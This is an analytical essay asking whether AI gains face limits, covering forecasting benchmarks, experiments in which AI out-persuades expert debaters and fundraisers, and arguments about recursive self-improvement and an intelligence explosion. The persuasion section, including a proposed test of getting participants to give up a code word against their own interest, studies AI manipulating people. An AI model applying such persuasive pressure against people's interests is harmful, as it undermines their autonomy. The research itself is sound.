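Teams of forecasters have less room to improve than individuals. If a forecaster's errors are random, with a typical size of ten percentage points, they add 0.01 to her expected score. Averaging the forecasts of ten such people, whose errors are independent, reduces the added amount to 0.001.

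However, the "true chance" in the formula depends on what the forecaster could have known. Suppose that half of the events that look 70 per cent likely to everyone really have a 95 per cent chance, and the other half a 45 per cent chance. A forecaster who could tell them apart would expect to score about 0.15 instead of 0.21. That improvement is about six times what the person who says 0.8 would gain by saying 0.7. The roulette computer made this kind of improvement.

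Forecasters can be well calibrated and still be far from the best possible. They are well calibrated if the events they call 20 per cent likely happen 20 per cent of the time. In a town where it rains on one day in five, someone who forecasts a 20 per cent chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated and gets a Brier score of 0.16, where 0 is perfect. Someone who could reliably predict whether it would rain the next day would score close to 0.

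### Two predictions by Narayanan and Kapoor

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that few real-world mental tasks are like chess, where machines far outperform people. They attribute the machines' lead in chess to speed, which they consider irrelevant in most areas. They think that in many other areas irreducible error is high and people are "essentially near that limit".

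"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. It makes this prediction most confidently for teams of people, especially teams with simple automated tools. It also predicts that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest.

Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the predictions need to be more precise. They aren't sure how much to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as poor calibration in forecasting or limited patience in persuasion. They also don't say how large a lead would be meaningful.

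The predictions could come true for reasons other than the proposed one. If people and machines forecast equally well, both might be near the limit, or both might be far below it and happen to be equal for now.

### Level with the superforecasters

Researchers have claimed for some time that language models can beat superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. *AI forecasting in 2026* casts doubt on the papers that make this claim, because they test models on questions whose answers were already known. A model may have seen the answer in its training text or in a search result. It is safer to ask about events that haven't happened yet and wait for the outcomes.

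ForecastBench compares the accuracy of AI systems and superforecasters. Some of its questions come from data series, such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. Others come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, and these more often concern one-off events. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best of them, from the British company Cassi, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several models, and uses another model to produce the final figure. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap as large as the one observed would occur by chance about 41 per cent of the time.

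Machines did best on the data questions, where it helps to look up many figures and work out how often something has happened before. Seventeen systems were ahead of the superforecasters in a preliminary ranking on these questions. Cassi's system was also the first model to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. The Institute nevertheless concluded that the overall results are more consistent with machines matching the superforecasters than beating them, because the margins of error overlap so much.

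The superforecasters on ForecastBench made their predictions in 2024, so comparing them with 2026 models requires a statistical extrapolation. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that every claim of parity compares constantly improving machines with a "frozen human baseline". Good Judgment has a financial interest in the answer because it sells forecasts by superforecasters, but the Institute itself says the extrapolation grows less reliable over time. It planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

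The market questions also call for caution because ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price, which is already a good forecast. A person and a machine that both stay near that price will get similar scores, even if one of them would do much better without it. Dominus, a pseudonymous analyst, calculated in *The copier line* (2026) that 442 of the 527 forecasters with enough resolved questions had done worse than the price they were shown. None had demonstrably beaten it after a correction for the number of forecasters tested, and Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest. (The correction is needed because if all 527 were exactly as good as the price, about 26 would still appear significantly better or worse by luck.)

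We would expect these results if market prices were close to the limit of what anyone can know. But some AI forecasters do seem to make money by betting against the market. The Hindustan Times reports that the company FutureSearch gained 6 per cent from June to September on a portfolio that started at $100,000. A developer at another company, Preseen, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. To do this, a gambler who staked everything each time at even odds would need to win about 16 times in a row, and about one in 65,000 such gamblers would do so by luck. The developer's result may reflect skill, but with enough traders we should expect a few such results by luck.

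### The cup and the professionals

On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time. According to the Hindustan Times, other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether an American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning bot, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. He beat four companies that had raised more than $15 million between them.

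The people in the cup aren't necessarily the best in the world, so their defeat is weak evidence about trained teams. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), written before the cup ended, calls recent tournament successes "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions", even though the writer works with Preseen. A year earlier he thought language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but he now thinks they are close. He attributes the models' improvement largely to speed and capacity. In half an hour an AI can do research that would take him a week, and for one question Preseen's system read election results from Ethiopia in Amharic.

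Metaculus also runs a stricter contest between bots and a team of ten professional forecasters, whom it chooses for their track records. This contest is the best test so far of Narayanan and Kapoor's first prediction. In spring 2026, both sides answered 99 questions about business, politics, technology and other subjects. The professionals had three days for each question and could see one another's forecasts and discuss them in comments. The bots could not see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus chose the ten best bots by their results on other questions and combined their forecasts into one.

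On a yes/no question, the bot team scores 100 × ln(b/h), where b and h are the probabilities that the bots and the Pros gave to the actual outcome. A score of 0 is a tie. If the Pros gave the actual outcome 50 per cent and the bots gave it 45, the bots would score −10.5. The table gives the average scores from Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* and from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, with the approximate shortfall in probability for each score.

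| Season | Bot team's average score | Probability given to the actual outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | −11.3 | 11% lower than the Pros' |
| Autumn 2024 | −8.9 | 9% lower |
| Winter 2025 | −17.7 | 16% lower |
| Spring 2025 | −20.0 | 18% lower |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1.2% lower |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% lower |

Neither lead in 2026 was statistically significant. The 95 per cent interval for the spring result runs from −4.87 to 2.37, which is consistent with a small advantage for either side but not with a lead like the one machines have in chess.

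Individual Pros did better against individual bots. In spring, nine of the ten Pros finished above every bot. In the summer results, which Wilson published in December, four did. One explanation is that single bots make larger random errors than single Pros, and combining bots removes most of those errors. Adding more bots doesn't always help. A team of the ten best bots scored −0.26 against the Pros, but a team of all 274 scored −12.08 because most of the additional bots were worse.

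So Narayanan and Kapoor's first prediction has held up so far, at least for teams and short-range questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* states that AI forecasters now "equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions. The evidence better supports "equal" than "beat", except perhaps on questions about data series.

Their explanation, that people are near the limit, is harder to assess. Machines went from far behind the Pros to level with them in about a year, and the results don't show that they have stopped improving. If the bot team's score stays close to zero for several more years while models keep improving at other things, that will be good evidence of a limit near the Pros' level. A clear lead for the bots would show that the Pros were not at the limit.

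### Years ahead, and "what if" questions

People's forecasts are less accurate for more distant events, but accuracy falls more slowly for some people than for others. The Hindustan Times describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from events that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Ordinary forecasters were therefore well short of the best possible accuracy, and superforecasters might be too at 300 days.

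Recent contests provide little evidence about long-range forecasting. The Metaculus Cup covers four months. In March 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* pointed out that the ForecastBench questions with known answers mostly had the shortest time horizons. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks human judgement still has an edge when forecasting years ahead, but good AI forecasters haven't existed for long enough to check.

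Conditional questions ask what will happen if something else happens first, such as how likely a stock market crash is if the Democrats win the next election. Governments and companies often care most about these questions. Astral Codex Ten reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on them around November 2025 and found it significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Experts who spoke to the blog's writer thought AI was still behind top superforecasters. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 461*, the company Cassi has replied that it is confident in its conditional forecasts and already sells them to institutions. Cassi is describing its own product, but the Institute is preparing a benchmark that should test the claim.

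Many conditional questions are meant to be about causes. A recession might make both a Democratic victory and a crash more likely, even if the victory didn't cause the crash. A forecaster could then give the right conditional probability and still mislead anyone who used it to decide how to vote. We can never directly check what would have happened if the election had gone the other way, so it is almost impossible to measure how much forecasters could still improve on such questions.

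### A quarter of an hour to change someone's mind

Experiments on persuasion are easier to score, because researchers can ask people what they think before and after a conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, report four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. They preregistered the experiments, publishing their plans before collecting the data.

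In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a partner, and rated their agreement again. The partner, assigned at random, was a person trying to persuade them, an AI trying to persuade them, or an AI that chatted about something unrelated. Nobody told participants which kind of partner they had. The persuasive conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes.

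To test the AI against strong opponents, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the policies, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win up to £1,000. The AI still beat every group. The figures below are in percentage points, and the shift is measured against the unrelated chat.

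| Human persuaders | Shift they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row compares the debaters with the AI in their own experiment. Before coaching, they trailed the AI by 6.0 points, measured in the same way. The coaching consisted of two four-hour sessions with a tool that let the debaters talk to the AI, see its instructions, see which of their own conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations. They made more factual claims afterwards, but their improvement of about one point wasn't statistically significant.

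Limiting the AI's speed and message length made much more difference. The debaters had averaged 54 words and about 95 seconds per message, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to about 55 words and 92 seconds, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95 per cent interval −1.7 to 1.6).

This result suggests that the AI won by saying more, not by arguing better. Across the groups, the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted how far opinions moved, whether or not the claims were true. The unrestricted AI made about 37 claims per conversation and the slowed one about 12. But the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. By the paper's figures, the coached debaters made only four or five claims per conversation, yet they tied with the slowed AI.

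Narayanan and Kapoor could cite the tie as evidence that people are as good at persuasion as machines, message for message. But they thought that speed rarely matters outside tasks like chess, and here it accounted for the AI's entire lead. A political campaign has no reason to slow its AI down to human speed. The experiment may also have slowed people more than real life would, since they couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. A team of people who shared the typing might have done better than any individual, but Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test one.

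So even champion debaters are not close to the best possible at persuading strangers in short typed conversations. The AI's lead over human persuaders was larger among participants who agreed less at the start. It was 8.7 points at the 25th percentile of starting agreement and 3.7 points at the 75th, perhaps partly because people who already agree have less room to move.

The machines' lead is much smaller in lasting persuasion. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The AI was still ahead by 1.5 points. This follow-up wasn't preregistered, and it didn't test the effect of many conversations over several months. People might also do better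 face to face, or with friends who already trust them.

### Is giving to charity against your own interest?

The fourth experiment comes closer to testing Narayanan and Kapoor's second prediction, because it asked people to give something up. After a conversation with an AI or with one of 18 canvassers, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm that had worked for the same charity from 2016 to 2023 and raised £824,297. On average, people who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more than people who had chatted about something else, and people who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more.

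Whether the prediction has failed depends on what counts as acting against one's own interest. If giving away money is enough, it has failed, because the AI outperformed trained people by a wide margin. But most people want things other than money. Someone who wants to help children, and learns from a conversation how far a small sum will go, may be acting on her own priorities when she donates. Narayanan and Kapoor had made this point in advance about an earlier test, in which an AI tried to get people to give up a £20 bonus. They remarked that people often give to charity voluntarily.

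Their reading is the more natural one, so the experiment doesn't refute their second prediction, but it does weaken their reason for it. They thought trained people were already near the limit of what persuasion can achieve, and these canvassers were not near it even with a cause they had years of practice presenting. The next time participants had £1 to give away, about four and a half months later, neither kind of persuader had a detectable effect.

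A better test would involve a choice that people themselves regard as a mistake. For example, researchers could give each participant a code word and £20, which they would lose if they revealed the word, and then have an AI or an experienced negotiator try to get it out of them. Participants would have nothing to gain by giving in and no good cause to support. If the AI got many more code words than the negotiators did, Narayanan and Kapoor would have to give up the prediction, at least for small stakes.

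## Does extra intelligence bring diminishing returns?

A task can leave much room for improvement without the improvement being worth the effort. People who say that intelligence has diminishing returns may mean that each gain in ability takes more effort than the last, or that each gain achieves less.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a company spent £1 million to raise the share of deductions its tax program finds from 90 to 95 per cent, and that the next two points would cost £2 million. The cost of improvement is rising, and if the program already finds all the large deductions, the benefit is falling too, because the rest save clients less. Either can happen without the other, since a cheap improvement might find only trivial deductions and an expensive one might find the deduction that keeps a client out of bankruptcy. Rising costs are a reason to expect progress to stall, while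 falling benefits are a reason to think further progress would matter little.

### Machines that design machines

Good's intelligence explosion depends on how much each improvement contributes to the next. Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, calls this the return on cognitive reinvestment. Chalmers calls the necessary assumption a "proportionality thesis", that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Under this thesis, a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer can build one that is 10 per cent more intelligent than itself. After 49 such generations, intelligence would have grown a hundredfold.

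Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to this process. A gain of 10 per cent might lead to one of 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The table shows intelligence as a multiple of its starting value under three patterns of gains.

| Gain in each generation | After 10 generations | After 100 generations | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 10%, 10%, 10%… | 2.6 | 13,800 | None |
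| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%… | 1.33 | 1.67 | None |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25%… | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.21 |

Walsh expects shrinking gains because most AI systems so far have improved easily at first and then only with great difficulty. He says that if each improvement is half the size of the last, a system can improve itself forever without more than doubling its intelligence. The improvements add up to twice the first one, so a system that began with a gain of 10 per cent would level off about 20 per cent above its starting level.

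Yampolskiy replies that shrinking gains can still add up without limit, as in the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on. This is correct, and the middle row of the table is an example. But after a million generations, intelligence in that row would have grown only 4.2 times, so unlimited growth can look much like a ceiling in practice.

Chalmers thinks it is plausible that returns are proportional to gains in intelligence, and that a 10 per cent gain might even bring breakthroughs worth much more than 10 per cent. He says that even among people, the relatively small difference in design ability between Turing and an average person led to the difference between a computer and nothing of importance.

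Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this is a single example from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that such gains would continue over many generations. He also points out that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than him but much less able to design a computer. Chalmers can avoid the second problem by applying his argument to programming ability instead of intelligence. He also needs the thesis to hold only over a limited range, but he has little evidence that it would hold even for 49 generations.

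Walsh makes a related point about learning. Neural networks became much better at recognising speech but no better at designing learning methods, which people had to do. Yampolskiy answers that a machine superior to people in every field would be superior at AI research too. That is true by definition, but we can't infer from it how much work each further improvement would take.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom puts the question as a formula:

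rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is design effort weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort one more unit of intelligence requires. If optimisation power is proportional to a machine's intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also falls as intelligence rises, growth is faster still, and in Bostrom's example intelligence approaches infinity after 18 months. A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy instead considers the case where designing machines has the same diminishing returns as chess. If the rate of improvement grows only as the logarithm of intelligence, then intelligence at time T grows roughly as T log T, which is only slightly faster than linear growth. The post's writer finds this very plausible, but nobody has measured which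 case applies.

### Are good ideas getting harder to find?

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back. The easiest fish are caught first, and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount produced fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the research needed to double the number of transistors on a chip rose eighteenfold. Thorstad says this pattern comes from the problems, not the people working on them, so machine researchers would face it too.

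Progress doesn't have to slow when each gain takes more research than the last, if each gain also adds researchers. At one doubling every two years, there were about 21 doublings from 1971 to 2014, and each needed roughly 14 per cent more research than the one before. If the researchers were programs running on the chips, and twice the computing power supported twice as many of them, each doubling would require 14 per cent more work but have twice as many workers to do it. It would therefore take 57 per cent as long as the last. This calculation leaves out the time needed to build factories and assumes that twice as many programs get twice as much done. But it shows that Thorstad's evidence about rising research effort doesn't by itself rule out acceleration.

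Thorstad also argues that enormous growth in computing has brought only modest growth in intelligence. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, yet few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey that found exponential growth in computing power produced only linear improvement in chess, Go, weather prediction and other fields. Whether chess improvement looks linear depends on the scale, though, because every 400 Elo points multiply a player's expected odds against a fixed opponent by ten. A program that gains 47 points a year, as the best ones did from 2006 to 2020, therefore multiplies its odds by ten about every eight and a half years.

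François Chollet made a broader version of this argument in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that science already improves itself, because its results include better tools for doing science, yet it progresses at a steady pace. For example, physics advanced about as much from 1900 to 1950 as from 1950 to 2000. He had earlier pointed out in *The Singularity is not coming* that progress was linear even though the number of scientists and engineers was growing exponentially.

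Yudkowsky answered the 2017 essay point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He broadly agrees with the essay about recent science but blames human bureaucracy, which he wouldn't expect to hold back a single machine. He says that progress clearly hasn't been linear over longer periods, and that the world economy has grown exponentially.

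Chollet's claim of steady progress is hard to check because nobody has a good measure of progress in physics. But even if he is right, more researchers could make a great difference for a while. Suppose that science advances steadily while research effort doubles every 15 years, because each advance takes twice as much effort as one made 15 years earlier. If machines suddenly multiplied the effort by a hundred, and it then went on doubling as before, the next five years would bring about 70 years' worth of progress at the old pace. The following ten years would bring only about 30 more, so returns would diminish severely, but science would still make about a century's worth of progress in 15 years. This calculation assumes that only a shortage of research effort limits progress.

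Human evolution also gives some evidence about returns. Chollet suggests that a brain with smarter parts has more trouble coordinating them. Yudkowsky asks why this didn't prevent people from becoming much smarter than chimpanzees. He infers that extra brain tissue brought increasing returns over the last few million years, as our ancestors' brains grew. Large brains use a lot of energy, so natural selection would otherwise have stopped enlarging them. However, the benefit may have come partly from outwitting other people. In that case, bigger brains could have helped individuals without making the species much better at solving problems.

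### What thinking cannot speed up

In the AI Podcast interview *François Chollet*, Chollet accepts that machines could accelerate science, but he doubts this would lead to an explosion, because improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck.

Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay, develops this idea with a term from economics. Dario Amodei heads the AI company Anthropic, and he imagines machines that are smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, run in millions of copies and work 10 to 100 times faster than people. He asks about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much a little more intelligence would add if everything else stayed the same. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. In the same way, a project may lack something other than intelligence:

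- Experiments take time, however fast the scientists think.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have many ingenious theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and a superintelligence might not choose much better.
- Institutions move slowly. Clinical trials have legal requirements, and people take time to change their habits.

Amodei adds the laws of physics and the unpredictability of chaotic systems, which no amount of intelligence would remove.

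If thinking takes 80 per cent of the time on a project and a machine does that part 100 times faster, the project takes 0.20 + 0.80/100 = 0.208 of its original time. That makes it only about 4.8 times faster. By Amdahl's law, even infinitely fast thinking would make it 5 times faster. The table gives the same calculation for other projects.

| Share of the time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Infinitely fast |
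|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

These figures assume that the machine thinks faster but makes the same decisions. Better decisions can save time even when more speed saves almost none. If the project that was 80 per cent thinking originally took ten years, two of those years were spent on experiments. Thinking 100 times faster reduces the total to about two years and one month, and any further speed can save only that month. But if the machine also plans well enough to need half as many experiments, it saves another year, and the project runs more than nine times as fast as it originally did.

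Yudkowsky guesses that AI researchers who thought 1,000 times faster but had ordinary computers might make progress 50 times faster. If researchers always split their work between thinking and waiting for computers in the same way, thinking would have to take up 98 per cent of their time. He also allows that computers 1,000 times faster might speed up progress by as much as five times, which would be impossible if researchers spent only 2 per cent of their time waiting for them. Both guesses can be right only if researchers change how they work. Yudkowsky expects the fast thinkers to run smaller experiments, for example, and researchers with faster computers might try out ideas that they would otherwise have analysed.

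Amodei expects intelligence to get around many obstacles, given time. Machines might learn from cells in a dish what now requires live animals, or help design a better system of clinical trials. He also thinks a lack of ingenuity has held biology back more than people usually assume. Scientists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. He estimates that scientists make about one discovery of this importance each year, that such discoveries drive more than half of progress in biology, and that many more talented researchers could increase their rate tenfold or more. The delay over CRISPR supports him, although it is easier to recognise a missed idea in hindsight than to know how many others remain.

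Institutions may be harder to get around. Arena Magazine's *Life Liberty and Superintelligence* argues that American healthcare and defence procurement suffer from a lack of political will rather than ideas. People have been proposing creative reforms for decades. A machine's proposals might be better, but somebody would still have to adopt them. Intelligence could help with this too, since persuasion and negotiation are skills, but the people who benefit from the present system could also use machines to defend it.

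In a footnote quoted in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion on LessWrong, Amodei also applies his view to AI that builds more powerful AI. He expects this to happen, but thinks decreasing marginal returns will make the effect smaller than people imagine. A commenter objects that he gives no reason for AI progress to stop at the level of the best people. Amodei's footnote allows for further progress, since he writes that AI will continue to get smarter quickly. His argument is about limits on what the extra intelligence can accomplish in the world, not on how intelligent machines can become.

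### From 69 steps to 693

Small gains in ability can also have increasingly large effects. Success on long tasks, like the earlier 20-step example, depends heavily on reliability. If a system gets each step right with probability p and its mistakes are independent, its chance of completing t steps without an error is p^t, which falls to one half after ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps.

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed with even odds |
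|---|---|
| 90% | About 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

If a system's accuracy on each step rises from 99 to 99.9 per cent, its score on a test of single steps rises by less than one point, but the length of task it has an even chance of completing grows tenfold. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) conclude in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that short tests can make progress look slower than it is.

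Researchers tested how far language models could get on a task that required almost no reasoning. Each model received a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. Each turn, the model was given one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. It had to answer without writing out intermediate steps.

All but the two smallest models were almost always right on the first turn. But even the best, with 32 billion parameters, made at least one mistake within 15 turns more than half the time. Larger models lasted many more turns than smaller ones, a difference barely visible in first-turn accuracy.

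The models also became less accurate as they went on, contrary to the simple formula. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of mistakes. The more mistakes these answers contained, the more the model made at turn 100. Accuracy fell somewhat even when the earlier answers were all correct, so the length of the history also contributed. Larger models were no better at resisting the effect of past mistakes, but models trained to reason before answering did resist it.

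Reasoning also increased the number of steps that models could carry out in a single turn. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete even four additions, while R1, a reasoning version of the same model, managed more than 100. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. The experiment shows how reliability limits long tasks, but it doesn't measure what the models could do at work.

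Thorstad challenged believers in an intelligence explosion to name a plausible measure of performance that grows exponentially. The evaluation organisation METR has since published one. It estimates the length of the programming tasks that a model completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Sinha and colleagues cite METR's finding that this length was doubling every seven months, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. By the formula, a system whose accuracy rises from 99 to 99.5 per cent and then to 99.75 per cent doubles the length of task it can complete each time, even though the gains in accuracy are shrinking.

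This is a good answer to the claim that each gain in ability achieves less, at least where long tasks are valuable. Sinha and colleagues argue that long tasks are valuable because employers often pay people for their time. But a system that can do jobs ten times as long isn't worth ten times as much to a customer who has only short jobs. The formula also leaves out the resources each gain requires. If every halving of the error rate required four times as much computing, systems could complete longer tasks, but each additional step would require more computing than the last.

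### Intelligence, power and tools

In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we should ask about power, the ability to change one's environment. Modern people differ little in biology from people who lived thousands of years ago, but have far more power because they have more knowledge and better tools. Since AI is another tool, they say, it should be compared with people who use AI, not with people working unaided.

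Chollet argues similarly that human intelligence lies mostly in civilisation. Someone born 10,000 years ago with great natural ability would never have learned to read, and couldn't have done much with their talent. He adds that people with exceptionally high IQs today don't have proportionally exceptional power.

Tools and knowledge explain why we can do more than our ancestors, but they help only a mind that can use them. In the 1930s, two psychologists raised a chimpanzee called Gua alongside their infant son, and she never learned to speak. Yudkowsky also objects that people are too similar to one another to show what a very different mind could do.

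He gives a chess match as evidence that a single mind can beat much more brainpower than its own. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a game against thousands of people who discussed their moves on an online forum, led by four strong players. The example shows how badly human groups can combine their abilities, but it is weaker evidence against Chollet, because Kasparov had learned from centuries of other people's games.

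People who use AI will keep up with it only as long as they improve its results. Suppose a program makes 10 mistakes in 100 tax returns. An accountant checks them, corrects five of the mistakes, and wrongly changes three returns that were right. That leaves eight mistakes, two fewer than the program made alone. A later program makes only two mistakes. If she corrects one but still wrongly changes three correct returns, that leaves four, twice as many as the program made alone.

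In 2005 two amateurs with ordinary computers won an online chess tournament that grandmasters using computers had also entered. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner rarely improves on their moves. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people's work to shift towards specifying tasks and supervising machines. People may well keep that role because they want to remain in charge, but that wouldn't show that they still improve the results.

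In software development, people still seem to be a bottleneck. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. This would fit a simple case where writing code is 36 per cent of the work behind a release and AI makes it 2.8 times faster, while the rest takes as long as before. The estimate is rough because 180 per cent was the largest effect and more activity doesn't always mean faster work.

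Downloads didn't rise in proportion. Machines that also took over testing and review might bring growth in releases closer to growth in code, but users would have no more time to try the new programs.
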